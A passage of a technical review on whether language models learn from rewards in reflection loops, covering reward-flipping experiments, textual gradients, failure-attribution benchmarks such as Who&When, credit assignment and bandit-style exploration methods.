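A third experiment looked for a more direct sign of learning. If the model treats rewards as reinforcement learning would, it should repeat an attempt more often when the attempt has a high reward and less often when it has a low one. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a memory of ten attempts at a programming problem and tracked the best and the worst. Their first measure is

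Δ = log p(attempt | all ten attempts) − log p(attempt | the other nine)

where p is the probability that the model writes exactly that attempt, and the logarithms are averages per token. A Δ of 0.416 means that seeing the attempt makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely, on average. For the second measure, they sampled 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the tracked attempt, ignoring superficial differences.

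| Condition | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Repeats of worst (%) | Repeats of best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Reward of the tracked attempt flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

All the reward effects go in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but they are small. The largest occurs when the worst attempt is labelled as the best, which raises Δ from 0.416 to 0.474. This increase of 0.058 is 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt without a reward. A bad attempt shown with its true low reward is still more than three times as common as with no memory.

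However, the 14 per cent figure depends on which conditions are compared. Δ for the worst attempt changes by 0.114 between the true and the flipped reward, which is 27 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt. Judging by the counts, the reward may matter more than exposure for the best attempt. Showing that attempt raised its repeat rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2. These counts are not very precise, since the appendix gives 2.4 per cent instead of 1.6 for the best attempt with a flipped reward.

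Position made a larger difference. When the best attempt came last in the memory, the model repeated it 13.2 per cent of the time (14.9 in the appendix), compared with 3.0 per cent in the normal order. Adding five more copies raised the rate to 22.8 per cent. This fits with OPRO, which did better when its list put the best solutions last. But moving the worst attempt to the end hardly changed how often the model repeated it. The attempt's low reward may have influenced the model, or the bad program may simply have been less plausible to it.

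One result in the appendix gives more support to the idea that models learn from rewards. When the model wrote a short thought about its memory before answering, it repeated the best attempt 5.7 per cent of the time and the worst 1.3 per cent. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0 and 2.5 per cent. Reasoning may therefore help a model act on rewards that otherwise have little effect, although it could also help the model judge the programs without using the rewards.

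### What makes an attempt useful

Kwon and colleagues also altered the attempts themselves. They gave the model fixed memories of ten attempts and measured its average reward:

| Contents of the memory | MBPP+ (share of tests passed) | ScienceWorld (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from the end of a full run of the loop | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, with the middle steps shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
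| The same, spliced together from different attempts | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or pieces of code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Shuffled and spliced attempts worked as well as intact ones, even though most of the spliced programs wouldn't run. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model relies on the form of an attempt and its relevance to the task, not on whether it is correct. But a shuffled attempt still contains the right actions or lines of code, and the model may pick them out. The result shows that the model doesn't need them in the right order.

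Whether the attempts are relevant clearly matters for programming, where using attempts at another task halved the score. In ScienceWorld, attempts at another task were about as useful as the loop's own history. All the ScienceWorld scores are negative because serious mistakes incur a large penalty, so this agent had few successes to learn from.

In a working reinforcement learner, later attempts should on average be better than early ones, and therefore more useful as memory. Here, attempts from the end of a run were no more helpful than independent attempts.

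Rewards did help when the program used them to choose which attempts went into the memory. On the programming tasks, a memory of the highest-scoring attempts led to better results than one of the lowest-scoring attempts. Random selection did somewhat worse than the highest-scoring memory, but the difference was within the variation between runs. OPRO's program uses scores in the same way.

### Why the two studies disagree

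| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with tests on Qwen3-32B and others | Qwen-3.5-9B, with some tests on five other small or mid-sized models |
| Attempts in the context | As many as fit | At most 10 |
| Instruction | To try something different or to earn a higher reward | For programming, only that the scores are test success rates; for ScienceWorld, to imitate high scores and avoid low ones |
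| Rewards | Often one for each step | One for each attempt |
| Changes to the rewards | All zero, or absent with a changed instruction | Flipped, random, zero or absent |
| Main measure | Best result so far | Result of the current attempt |

Model size could explain part of the conflict, since larger models may be better at working out what a list of scores implies. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 9 billion parameters and say that models above 100 billion remain untested.

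The length of the memory is another likely factor. On the programming tasks, Kwon's loop stores every attempt but shows the model a random 10 of them. Once it has stored 50, any one attempt appears in only a fifth of the prompts. If only one attempt succeeded, most prompts omit it, and an accurate reward on it can't help in those prompts. In Song's method, the successful attempt stays in the context as long as there is room. Song's loop performed worse when it kept only three attempts, which fits this explanation, although a shorter memory also contains fewer attempts to copy from.

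The instructions probably matter less. In ScienceWorld, Kwon's prompt explicitly asked the model to imitate attempts with high scores, yet flipping the numerical rewards made no clear difference. When words such as "failure" and "partial success" replaced the numbers, flipping the rewards noticeably lowered performance, evidently because the model interpreted words better than numbers.

Song's rewards were also more detailed. In ScienceWorld, they appeared beside each action, so the model could see which step had earned 66 points. Kwon's prompt gave only the total for the episode, so the model would have had to work out which step was useful.

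Scoring by the best result so far makes Song's gains look larger and steadier. It can't explain why those gains exceed the ones from independent attempts, which were scored the same way, but it could explain why Song's ablations show a clearer effect of rewards than Kwon's curves do. A reward that makes attempts more varied without improving their average would raise Song's measure and leave Kwon's unchanged.

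The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Running Song's prompt on a large model with flipped rewards would be much more informative, because a large drop in performance would rule out the explanation that the attempts alone produce the gains.

### When the reward supplies missing information

Kwon's conclusion resembles an older finding about *in-context learning*, in which a model reads examples of a task with their correct answers before it attempts a new case. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models examples from 26 datasets, with random answers in place of the correct ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples helped mainly by showing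 the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

These were tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, which a language model can often do without correct examples. Kwon and colleagues propose that rewards work like the labels in those examples, and that the model mostly follows its existing preferences regardless of the rewards. On this view, direct in-context reinforcement learning is ordinary in-context learning with an extra field for the reward.

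Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, found a much larger effect of rewards. Their models had to sort customer queries and other short texts into up to 150 categories without a list of the categories. After each guess, the program told the model in words whether it was right, but not the correct answer. Later prompts contained a random selection of about a tenth of the past guesses. The researchers measured accuracy on texts that the loop hadn't used. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets:

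| Past guesses in the context | Banking77, accuracy (%) | CLINC150, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Only right guesses | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| All guesses, 10 per cent of feedback inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Only wrong guesses | 21.4 | 20.8 |

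Inverting the feedback lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on one dataset and 13.4 on the other, compared with true feedback on all guesses. This is clear evidence that the model used the rewards. Accuracy on CLINC150 still rose by about 20 points with inverted feedback, so seeing past queries and guesses helped by itself, as in Kwon's experiments. Monea and colleagues understate the gains without true rewards when they call them negligible.

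The best results came from keeping only the right guesses. The program then selects the examples, and the model reads a list of correct ones, much as in ordinary in-context learning, except that the model had to find the correct answers itself. In a simpler version that kept every guess in the context, the model did not learn effectively until the program removed the wrong ones. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them, which fits the effect of the short thought in Kwon's appendix.

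They then replaced the category names with randomly numbered labels such as "label_1234", so that the model couldn't use knowledge from training to guess a category from its name. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent when the program kept the right guesses, but didn't improve without rewards.

These results may differ because a reward matters most when it provides information the model can't work out alone. A model that rereads one of its old programs can often find the mistake without a score, but without feedback it can't tell whether "label_1234" was right or how closely its text matches an abstract it has never seen. Model size may matter too. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters all improved on Monea's tasks, but the smaller ones levelled off at lower accuracies.

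### Rewards and written reflections

None of this settles the question for Reflexion, because Kwon and colleagues explicitly limit their main claim to raw attempts with rewards. They did run one condition in which Qwen-3.5-9B read a written reflection instead of the attempts. The reflection summarised what was going wrong and what a better attempt should change. They measured how often the next program matched any of the ten stored attempts:

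| What the model read | Programs matching a stored attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 16.3 |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5 |
| Attempts with every reward set to 0 | About 27 |
| Attempts with an instruction to try something different | About 30 |
| Attempts and a reflection | About 18 |
| Only a reflection | About 12 |

The model copied raw attempts when they were in its context, and neither low rewards nor a direct instruction did much to prevent this. A reflection reduced copying to below the level with no memory. The reflection may have steered the model away from the failed attempts, but attempts at a different problem lowered the rate almost as much, to about 13 per cent, so some of the reduction may come from having any other text in the context.

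Less copying didn't necessarily mean better results. In ScienceWorld, reflections performed about as well as raw attempts with true rewards. A model can also repeat an old mistake in a new answer. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models that reflected on a failure and tried again made the same type of error in 85.4 per cent of 567 attempts. Their scores improved, but two of the reflection formats were statistically indistinguishable from simply retrying.

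In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) isolated one reason why replacing a raw attempt with a description might help. He studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that had just made a failed tool call or written a program that failed. Recording the failure in the context raised the odds of each token of the failed action by a factor of 2.8. When he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, the models were still much more likely to repeat the action. The presence of the action in the context accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, and the error message made little difference.

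Telling the model not to repeat the action didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt was worse, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the action with an automatically generated description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect. A written reflection likewise changes the context without repeating the failed action word for word, so it could help even if the model makes no use of the reward's content. Larger models may copy less than the ones Gumaan tested.

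If written lessons really improve an agent's policy, their content should matter. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four frameworks, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which agents apply lessons from earlier tasks to new ones. They corrupted the lessons, swapped them for irrelevant text or replaced them with meaningless symbols. These changes usually had little effect on performance, but emptying or replacing the raw records of past attempts lowered it considerably.

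One of the frameworks, ReasoningBank, gives the model only written lessons. Removing them lowered performance on all four groups of web tasks, but with corrupted lessons, irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols in their place, the model did almost as well as with the originals, and sometimes slightly better. The pattern also held for stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues attribute it partly to vague lessons and partly to tasks that the models could already do. A model may be less likely to ignore a note about one specific failure, as in Reflexion, than a general lesson from another task.

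These experiments change the lessons or compare them with raw attempts, but they don't change the reward that the model reads before it writes a lesson. To test the reward's effect in Reflexion, researchers could mark a successful attempt as a failure, ask for a reflection, and check whether the model invents a fault and then abandons what worked. If the model instead wrote that the attempt looked correct and repeated it, it would be relying on its own judgement rather than the reward.

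## Working out which action caused a failure

Even an accurate reward is usually a single score for a whole attempt, so the learner still has to work out which of its actions led to that score. This is called *credit assignment*. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves it with statistics from many attempts, whereas in a reflection loop the model reads one attempt and tries to identify the cause.

### Credit from many attempts

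The crudest solution, which REINFORCE uses, is to credit each action with all the reward that came after it. Subtracting a baseline makes poor outcomes count against an action, but a single bad move at the end still counts against the good moves before it. A finer measure is the *advantage* of an action, which compares it with what the agent usually achieves from the same state:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

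Here q(s, a) is the action value and v(s) the value of the state, as in policy iteration.

Suppose the kitchen agent is at the counter and hasn't picked up the tomato. It takes the tomato with probability 0.4 and walks to the fridge without it with probability 0.6. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time after taking the tomato and 10 per cent of the time after walking away, v is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Taking the tomato then has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and walking away has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20.

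The agent doesn't know these numbers in advance, but it can estimate an advantage with the *temporal-difference error*, which is the reward from a step plus the value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Taking the tomato moves the agent from a state worth 0.30 to one worth 0.60, so the error is +0.30, and the agent can calculate it before the attempt ends. If the agent then wanders off and runs out of steps, the value falls from 0.60 to 0 and the later errors add up to −0.60. The wandering gets the blame, and taking the tomato keeps its credit. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.30 would have assigned −0.30 to every action in this attempt.

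As with REINFORCE, the agent doesn't need to understand why an action works, because the effects of luck and its other choices average out over many attempts. An action that makes no difference ends up with an advantage near zero, however many failures it appears in. But the agent needs more attempts to compare actions with similar success rates. At two standard errors, it has to try each action five or six times to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but about 700 times to distinguish 35 from 30 per cent.

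### Credit from one attempt

Shinn and colleagues use the term "credit assignment" for finding the mistake in a trajectory. In their view, one strength of written feedback is that it can propose a change to a particular action, which is hard to derive from a single number. They say a model can read a failed attempt, infer that one action led to the wrong actions after it, and write down what the agent should have done instead.

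Diagnosing a failure this way is fast because the model's training already covers a good deal about the world, so it doesn't need six attempts to learn that an agent must be holding a tomato to chill it. But the diagnosis in the note is a claim about an attempt that never happened, and Reflexion doesn't test that claim separately. If the next trial succeeds, the loop stops, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

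An example from Reflexion's appendix shows how a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed. The agent is in a bedroom and has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Its first trial goes as follows:

1. The agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a desk lamp. It starts by searching the drawers.
2. It goes to desk 1, where it sees a mug and a desk lamp among other objects, and takes the mug.
3. It decides to look for a desk lamp, starting with desk 1. The command to go there has no effect, presumably because the agent is already there.
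4. It goes to desk 2, which has another mug but no lamp. The agent nevertheless concludes that it has found the lamp.
5. It tries to use the lamp twice. Nothing happens, and the trial fails.

The agent went wrong in step 3, when it was holding the mug beside the lamp and only had to turn the lamp on. In its reflection, the agent instead attributes the failure to the order of its search, saying it "should have looked for the desklamp first". It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1, and plans to go there, find the lamp and then look for the mug.

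In the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1 and restates its original plan, with the mug first and the lamp second. It takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. The agent ignored the advice about the order, and its success shows that taking the mug first did not cause the failure. Shinn and colleagues still present this as an example of the agent recognising the correct order. The useful part of the note was probably the lamp's location, though a second try might also have succeeded without any note.

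"The lamp is on desk 1" is a fact about the task, not a correction of how the agent acts. It improves the policy for this task because the room resets to the same layout, but it would be useless or misleading in another bedroom. A correction such as "before walking away, check whether the next object you need is within reach" would address the actual mistake and apply in any room.

Shinn and colleagues describe two ways in which memory helps with the household tasks. The agent can spot an early mistake in a long attempt and choose differently, or it can use its notes to search a room thoroughly over several trials. In the second case, the notes may be little more than a list of places already searched. The published success rates combine both effects. Moving the objects between trials would separate the two effects, because only notes about behaviour would still be useful.

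### Textual gradients

Some methods pass criticism backwards through a system in a fixed sequence. Pryzant and colleagues introduced the idea for single prompts in 2023 with ProTeGi, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues extended it to systems of several model calls with TextGrad. Both methods use terms from *backpropagation*, which calculates a neural network's gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, starting from the error in the output.

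Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the analogy for a model that answers questions under a prompt. A template combines the question, the model's answer and the correct answer into a text that stands in for the numerical error. Three further model calls follow:

1. The model says how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. This corresponds to the derivative of the error with respect to the answer.
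2. It says how the prompt should change so that the answer improves in this way. This corresponds to applying the chain rule.
3. It rewrites the prompt. This corresponds to a step of gradient descent.

The same procedure can identify which steps in a longer chain contributed to a failure. Suppose a model uses one prompt to write a search query and a second to answer a question from the results. Criticism of the answer might lead to criticism that the results covered the wrong year, and then to advice that the first prompt should include an instruction to put dates in the query.

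"Gradient" here means a suggested direction of change that starts from a fault in the output. A real gradient also has a size, because it gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. These rates multiply exactly along the chain, and gradients from different examples can be added together. Textual criticisms are concatenated instead, as *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) describes. Melcer and colleagues note that the analogy leaves the step size undefined. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds that a textual gradient doesn't specify which part of the prompt to change, so it first has the model mark the words to edit.

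In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) gave an optimiser verbal versions of step size and momentum, with mixed results. They also found that ProTeGi's edits to the prompt for a set of arithmetic problems were so large that performance dropped in the first step.

The template also includes the correct answer, which gives the model more information than a reward would.

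### Testing the gradient metaphor

If written criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with unfamiliar operators. Each run updated the prompt ten times using 30 training questions, and they ran the basic version of each method 30 times.

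Giving the optimiser wrong answers did not significantly lower test accuracy on any of the three datasets. Leaving the answers out lowered it only on the logic puzzles. Asking for a new prompt in one call worked about as well as using the backward chain, except on the logic puzzles, where the chain did better. In longer runs of 100 updates on the same 30 questions, the prompts did not overfit. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the model did not learn to give them.

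Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the optimised prompts contain mainly general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit. Such advice helps whether or not the training answers are right, much as examples with random labels still helped the models that Min and colleagues tested. Melcer and colleagues used only one model, and even their comparisons with 30 runs could reliably detect only large effects. But wrong answers would do severe damage in ordinary gradient training, so if they had only a small effect here, that would still count against the metaphor.

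One especially successful prompt told the model that the logic puzzles always have definite answers and that any temptation to conclude "unknown" was a sign to dig deeper. The first claim is false, because some puzzles leave a character's honesty undetermined. The instruction arose after the model answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. A critic model wrongly claimed that all three were telling the truth, though one character's honesty was undetermined. Later steps turned this claim into a general rule, which raised accuracy because the model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong.

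When the feedback came from the correct answers, the prompts usually gave milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often didn't follow this advice fully and gave up early. A false diagnosis therefore produced the better prompt, and the false diagnosis about the mug also came before a success.

Ye and colleagues found a similar case in arithmetic. They gave their optimiser examples of base-8 addition without telling it the base. It proposed adding 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers were below 50, and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the right result for 5 + 6, which is 13 in base 8, and for 75 + 7, which is 104. But it gives 5 for 1 + 2, instead of 3. They regard this as possible *shortcut learning*, in which a system finds a rule that fits its examples but not the task.

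### How often models find the failing step

A higher score therefore doesn't show that a model found the cause of its errors. Testing whether it did requires failures whose cause is known. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on tasks such as web research. In their benchmark, Who&When, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step with the *decisive error*. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is the correct answer.

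Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels and settled these by discussion, so the correct answer isn't always obvious to people either.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs for the error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones up to 130. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the exact step, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

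| Correct step (%) | Short logs, answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, answer given | Long logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

When the methods were not given the correct answer, a condition Zhang and colleagues compare to self-reflection, all of them did worse on short logs than choosing a step at random. Reading step by step was the most accurate way to find the step that caused the failure, averaging 14.2 per cent over the four conditions. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to find the agent responsible, at 53.5 per cent. On the longest logs, accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero.

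Errors in diagnosing single failures can partly cancel out over many cases. On the long logs, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. An optimiser that bases each change on many failures may therefore do better than one that relies on a single diagnosis, for much the same reason that reinforcement learning averages over attempts.

Newer models are considerably better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When:

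| Correct step (%) | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Zheng and colleagues appear, judging by the percentages, to have tested on only 63 short and 28 long logs. With 28 logs, a score of 36 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The improvement over GPT-4o is still too large to be due to chance, but the models missed the decisive step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

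Models find the approximate step that caused a failure much more often than the exact one. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read Who&When logs step by step named the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases and came within three steps of it in about 60 per cent. An error of three steps might not matter much in a note about a long attempt, but in the bedroom example a three-step margin would cover most of the trial.

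Zheng and colleagues also tested smaller models with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to identify the failing step from a model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5-7B on short logs, the probe was right 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent for the model's own answers with the best prompt. They conclude that models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. However, only the probe was trained on labelled logs, so some of the gap may come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a log the decisive error tends to occur.

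Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark from 2026, does not rely on anyone's judgement of the cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), each case was made by inserting an error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because accuracy on them is "nearly saturated".

That result matters for Reflexion, which also uses a single agent. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, which could reveal where the error is. The agent's reasoning continued normally after the mug-and-lamp mistake, so it gave no such clue.

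A model's accuracy also depends on the record it reads. Who&When logs contain only what each agent produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark that also includes the context each agent received at every step. Zheng and colleagues note that complete records can improve accuracy substantially.

### Comparing attempts

A model can judge the cause of a failure better if it also sees a success. In the bedroom, the agent took the mug first in both trials, so taking it first can't explain why only one of them failed. Immediately after taking the mug, the agent used the lamp at desk 1 in the successful trial but went to desk 2 in the failed one, which suggests that going to desk 2 was the mistake. Reflexion never makes this comparison, because it writes notes only after failures and stops at the first success.

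Several methods use successful attempts in this way. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists one that contrasts failed paths with successful ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model on 103 successful runs alone and tests whether it can locate the faulty steps in 88 failures. Training-Free GRPO has a frozen model compare a group of attempts at the same task and write down what it learns.

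The comparison resembles an advantage estimate, since it measures an attempt against others from the same starting point. But two attempts usually differ in many actions, and the model still has to guess which difference affected the outcome. More attempts would help, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Feedback at every step

Another approach is to assess each action as it happens. In *ReflexGrad*, Kadu and Krishnan (2026) have a model score the agent's progress from 0 to 10 after every action in the household tasks. Every three steps, the model revises the agent's instructions with a textual gradient based on the most recent actions. If five scores in a row fall below 4, it instead diagnoses the cause of the problem and writes a new plan, which the agent follows for five steps without further revisions.

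In one run, the agent has to heat a tomato and tries to use the stove. The scores stay low, which triggers a diagnosis that heating requires a microwave in this environment. The agent then heats the tomato in the microwave and completes the task.

Kadu and Krishnan tested each part separately on all 134 tasks, with ten runs per version and at most 15 steps per task. The agents saw no worked examples and had only one attempt.

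| Tasks solved (%) | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 46.3 | 35.1 |
| Diagnosis only | 53.0 | 42.5 |
| Textual gradients only | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Both | 88.1 | 75.4 |

Frequent small revisions helped much more than diagnosis alone, and combining the two gained more than the sum of their separate gains. Some of this may come from extra computation. With GPT-5, the combined version made about 60 more model calls per task than the agent without feedback, while diagnosis alone made 25 more. The diagnosis-only version is also not a fair test of Reflexion, which retries the whole task after writing a note. Kadu and Krishnan work for QpiAI, the company that developed the method, and presented it at a workshop.

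A progress score after every action resembles a temporal-difference error, but the model assigns the score from its general knowledge, whereas a temporal-difference error depends on values that the agent has learned from past outcomes. The model can therefore score the first attempt sensibly, but its scores don't become more accurate with experience.

In one typical run with Qwen-3-8B, 33 tasks remained unsolved. In 21 of them, the agent failed to identify which appliance or piece of furniture to use. For example, it correctly diagnosed that the food wasn't heating but didn't work out that it needed the microwave. In another eight, the agent identified what to do but didn't reach the right place in time, and in the last four, the model gave high scores to irrelevant actions. A learner that tried every appliance and kept track of the results would eventually find the microwave without prior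 knowledge of which appliance to use.

### Running the alternative

A diagnosis claims that a different action would have led to a better outcome, and the most direct test is to try that action. The program restores the environment to its state before the suspected mistake, substitutes the other action and lets the agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title that such a test is necessary, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such replays to assess diagnoses of agent failures.

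In the bedroom example, the program could return to the moment after the agent took the mug and substitute the command to turn on the lamp, and the task would succeed at once. To test the reflection's claim about the order, the program could restart the task and make the agent find the lamp first. If the agent still walked away from the lamp after picking up the mug, the claim would be wrong.

One rerun is not enough if the agent's behaviour is partly random, because it might have succeeded the second time anyway. The program therefore also has to rerun the original action. The difference between the two success rates estimates the difference between the actions' advantages, so the method estimates the same quantity as ordinary reinforcement learning. The method differs from the definition in Who&When, which assumes that the later steps are correct too, because in a rerun the agent takes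 those steps itself and can make its usual mistakes.

This brings back some of the repeated trials that reflection was supposed to avoid. Distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 30 per cent at two standard errors takes about 20 reruns of each action. Testing one alternative at every step of a 15-step attempt would take about 600 reruns, but testing only the step blamed in the reflection would take about 40. The reruns would then check a hypothesis drawn from the model's knowledge. This is practical in a simulator that can restore an earlier state, but not after an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

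## Exploration: whether the loops try new strategies

Rerunning an attempt with a different action can confirm a diagnosis, but only if the loop proposes the right alternative. An agent that always repeats the action that has worked best so far may never try it. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which sometimes means choosing an action that currently looks worse.

### Why the best-looking action isn't always the right choice

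The simplest test of exploration is a bandit task. Suppose there are two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.6 and button B with a probability of 0.4, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities. It presses each button once. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A gives nothing and B gives 1. An agent that always presses the button with the higher average reward will then press B forever. B's average can't fall to zero after that first reward, and A's stays at zero because the agent never presses A again.

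*Regret* measures what such mistakes cost. It is the expected total reward of the best action minus the expected total reward of the actions the agent took:

Regret(T) = T × μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ* is the highest such average, and T is the number of rounds. The unlucky agent loses 0.2 per round, or about 20 over 100 rounds and 200 over 1,000. Pressing buttons at random forever still loses 0.1 per round on average. A good algorithm explores less as it learns more. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates a classic result that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T in the long run, and that the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm achieves this rate.

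UCB gives every action a bonus for being poorly tested. In the version used by Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(1 / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the action. *Thompson sampling* works by chance instead. It keeps a probability distribution over each button's true payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and presses the button with the higher draw. The table applies both algorithms to an agent that has pressed A 25 times and B only four times. For Thompson sampling, all payout rates were equally likely at the start.

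| | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | 25 | 4 |
| Payouts | 15 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| UCB bonus | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| UCB total | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 66% | 34% |

UCB presses B because it is less certain about B, although A has the better record. If B then fails twice, its total drops to 0.74 and the agent returns to A. A's bonus shrinks as well, so if A keeps succeeding 60 per cent of the time, the agent tries B again after about 50 presses of A. Thompson sampling also uses uncertainty to direct exploration. It presses B about a third of the time, but would do so only about 1 per cent of the time if the agent had pressed each button 250 times with the same averages.

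### What makes one attempt differ from the next

Reflection loops have several sources of novelty, but few of them take account of what the agent has already tried or how often. The simplest is the *sampling temperature*, which sets how randomly each token is chosen, regardless of the agent's past attempts. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) also points out that temperature varies tokens, not actions. "Open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different outcomes, whereas two differently worded outputs can amount to the same command.

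Llama-3.1-8B chose one of five buttons in each of 500 rounds. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent.

| Method | Presses of the best button (%) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 13.1 | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 67.5 | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 70.3 | 28.7 |
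| Always the best average so far | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 74.3 | 25.7 |
| UCB | 82.4 | 17.6 |

The results at temperatures 0 and 0.7 are consistent with the model settling on one button immediately in each of the 20 runs and picking the right one twice by chance. A temperature of 1.5 helped a great deal in this task, but in a text-based cooking game it reduced the model's score from 39.4 per cent to zero. Gurjar and colleagues found that high temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent actions.

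A loop can also generate several candidates per step. OPRO draws eight proposals at random, and the program scores them. DORA prompts the model for a list of 20 actions and discards any that the agent has already taken in the same situation. It ranks the rest mainly by the probability the model assigns them, and picks one with some randomness. Discarding used actions is a crude form of directed exploration, but the ranking isn't, because it measures the model's confidence in an action rather than how much the agent has yet to learn about that action's reward.

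DORA raised Llama-3.1-8B's score in the cooking game from 40.7 to 50.2 per cent. The agent repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA, compared with 612 times without it. Choosing at random from the same candidates did worse than using no exploration method, so variety alone wasn't enough. On household tasks, the agent succeeded once in 36 attempts with DORA and never without it.

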